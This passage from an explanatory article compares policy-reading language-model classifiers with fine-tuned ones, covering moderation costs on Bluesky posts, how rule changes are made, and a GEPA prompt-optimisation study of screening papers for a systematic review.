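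Posts with images already take longer to process, so the policy adds proportionately less time. Gemma 4 handled about 49 of these posts a minute with Bluesky's full policy and 61 with only the label descriptions. For Gemini 3.5, using the full policy raised the cost of processing all 4,000 posts from $26 to $49, or from $6.50 to $12.25 per 1,000. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months, about 3.7 million a day. At these rates, moderating every post with the full policy would take about 53 copies of Gemma 4 running continuously, or cost about $46,000 a day with Gemini. Posts without images would reduce both figures.

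Smaller policy-reading models reduce computation by leaving out the explanation. CoPE answers with a single digit in under 200 milliseconds on one data-centre processor. That may still be too slow to check posts before they appear, since Chakrabarti and colleagues themselves put the limit for real-time filtering at 100 milliseconds.

OpenAI limits its use of computing power by running small trained classifiers first and sending only the posts they select to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. Editing the policy text will also not be enough if a new rule covers a kind of post that the small classifiers do not pass on. Those posts will not reach Safety Reasoner unless OpenAI retrains or adjusts the classifiers too.

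### The cost of changing a rule

Suppose the phone company decides that refund requests after an outage belong in billing, and that about 200 of its 5,000 sorted messages are such requests. Staff can update a prompt by writing a sentence. To update a fine-tuned classifier, they have to find those messages, correct their labels and retrain the model. Retraining a large model with LoRA might take about an hour of computing. Either way, they need messages labelled under the new rule to test the result.

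The saving is largest when a rule covers something new and no labelled examples exist. In March 2026, OpenAI released safety policies for teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). Developers who already ran the model could adopt them without collecting posts.

Other designs may narrow this advantage. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), one model describes a post in words and a second model applies the policy to the description. The second model was trained without real examples of violations, yet its F1 came within 0.2% of that of a version trained on all the data. The system in *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores past decisions instead of rules. It finds the cases most similar to a new post and takes a vote among their labels, so staff change the policy by relabelling cases. Staff can inspect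 every precedent but have to infer the rule behind it.

OpenAI reports that it can update Safety Reasoner's policies in less time than retraining would take, and that it often launches a product under strict policies and adjusts them later. This is good evidence that a company can maintain a classifier by editing text, but much weaker evidence of precise control, because OpenAI does not report how many decisions an edit changed as intended and how many by accident. Majumdar and colleagues call the effect of policy changes on such models an open question.

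Deployment records are also a poor measure of accuracy because they leave out violations that nobody caught. The researchers reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not flagged but that resembled posts it had flagged, and judged 34.6% of them to be violations. Companies' own tests usually rely on private policies and labels, and rarely include a classifier fine-tuned on the same examples.

### Screening studies for evidence reviews

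Researchers writing a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, first read hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which papers to examine in full. The criteria seldom change during a review, so a written prompt is attractive mainly because other researchers can check how it was used. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (Susnjak, 2026) sets out a procedure for this. The review's inclusion criteria and answer format stay fixed, while GEPA rewrites the surrounding instructions on how to apply the criteria.

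Missing a relevant study is worse than reading an irrelevant one, so the score that GEPA maximizes penalizes it more. A correct decision scores 1, a wrongly included paper 0.4 and a wrongly excluded one 0. If a paper has probability p of being relevant, including it scores p + 0.4(1 − p) on average and excluding it scores 1 − p, so including it is better when p is above 0.375. With equal penalties the cutoff would be 0.5, so this is only a mild preference for inclusion. A team that considered a missed study ten times as bad as an unnecessary reading would have to raise the 0.4 to 0.9, which lowers the cutoff to about 0.09. Moderation systems can instead set the balance after training. The system in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the probability of a violation and compares it with a threshold.

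Susnjak used Qwen-2.5-7B to test the procedure on a review of research into predicting software defects. GEPA used 59 papers for training and 59 for validation, and the test set contained about 1,076 others. The table gives averages over five random splits.

| GEPA's budget (full evaluations) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of papers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting prompt) | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.840 | 0.704 |
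| 2 | 0.762 | 0.938 | 0.839 | 0.768 |
| 6 | 0.792 | 0.907 | 0.842 | 0.719 |
| 12 | 0.799 | 0.905 | 0.848 | 0.706 |
| 24 | 0.811 | 0.855 | 0.829 | 0.661 |

The best F1 was only 0.008 above the starting prompt's, and the largest budget made the result worse, perhaps because GEPA overfitted its instructions to 59 validation papers. With the smallest budget, the optimized prompt missed about 28 fewer relevant papers but sent 69 more to full reading, a trade the scoring was meant to encourage. However, the gain in recall varied between splits by almost as much as its average. Susnjak presents the experiment as a demonstration of the procedure and did not test fine-tuning.

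The procedure's main product is a record of the criteria, the starting and final prompts, the scoring rule, the search settings, the random seeds, the data split, the software versions and every prediction. With each decision, the model also lists two to five short notes on which criteria the paper meets or fails, and a correct decision without adequate notes scores at most 0.6. The notes make decisions quicker to review, but like any explanation from a model, they may not give the real reason for the label.

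The saved prompt is more dependable evidence because it is exactly what the model received. The fixed criteria cover studies that predict software defects, but the instructions in one of GEPA's final prompts also covered studies predicting "change-proneness" and "build breakage", which are not necessarily defects. GEPA's search had widened the review's scope without changing the criteria, and a reviewer reading the prompt could find and delete those words.
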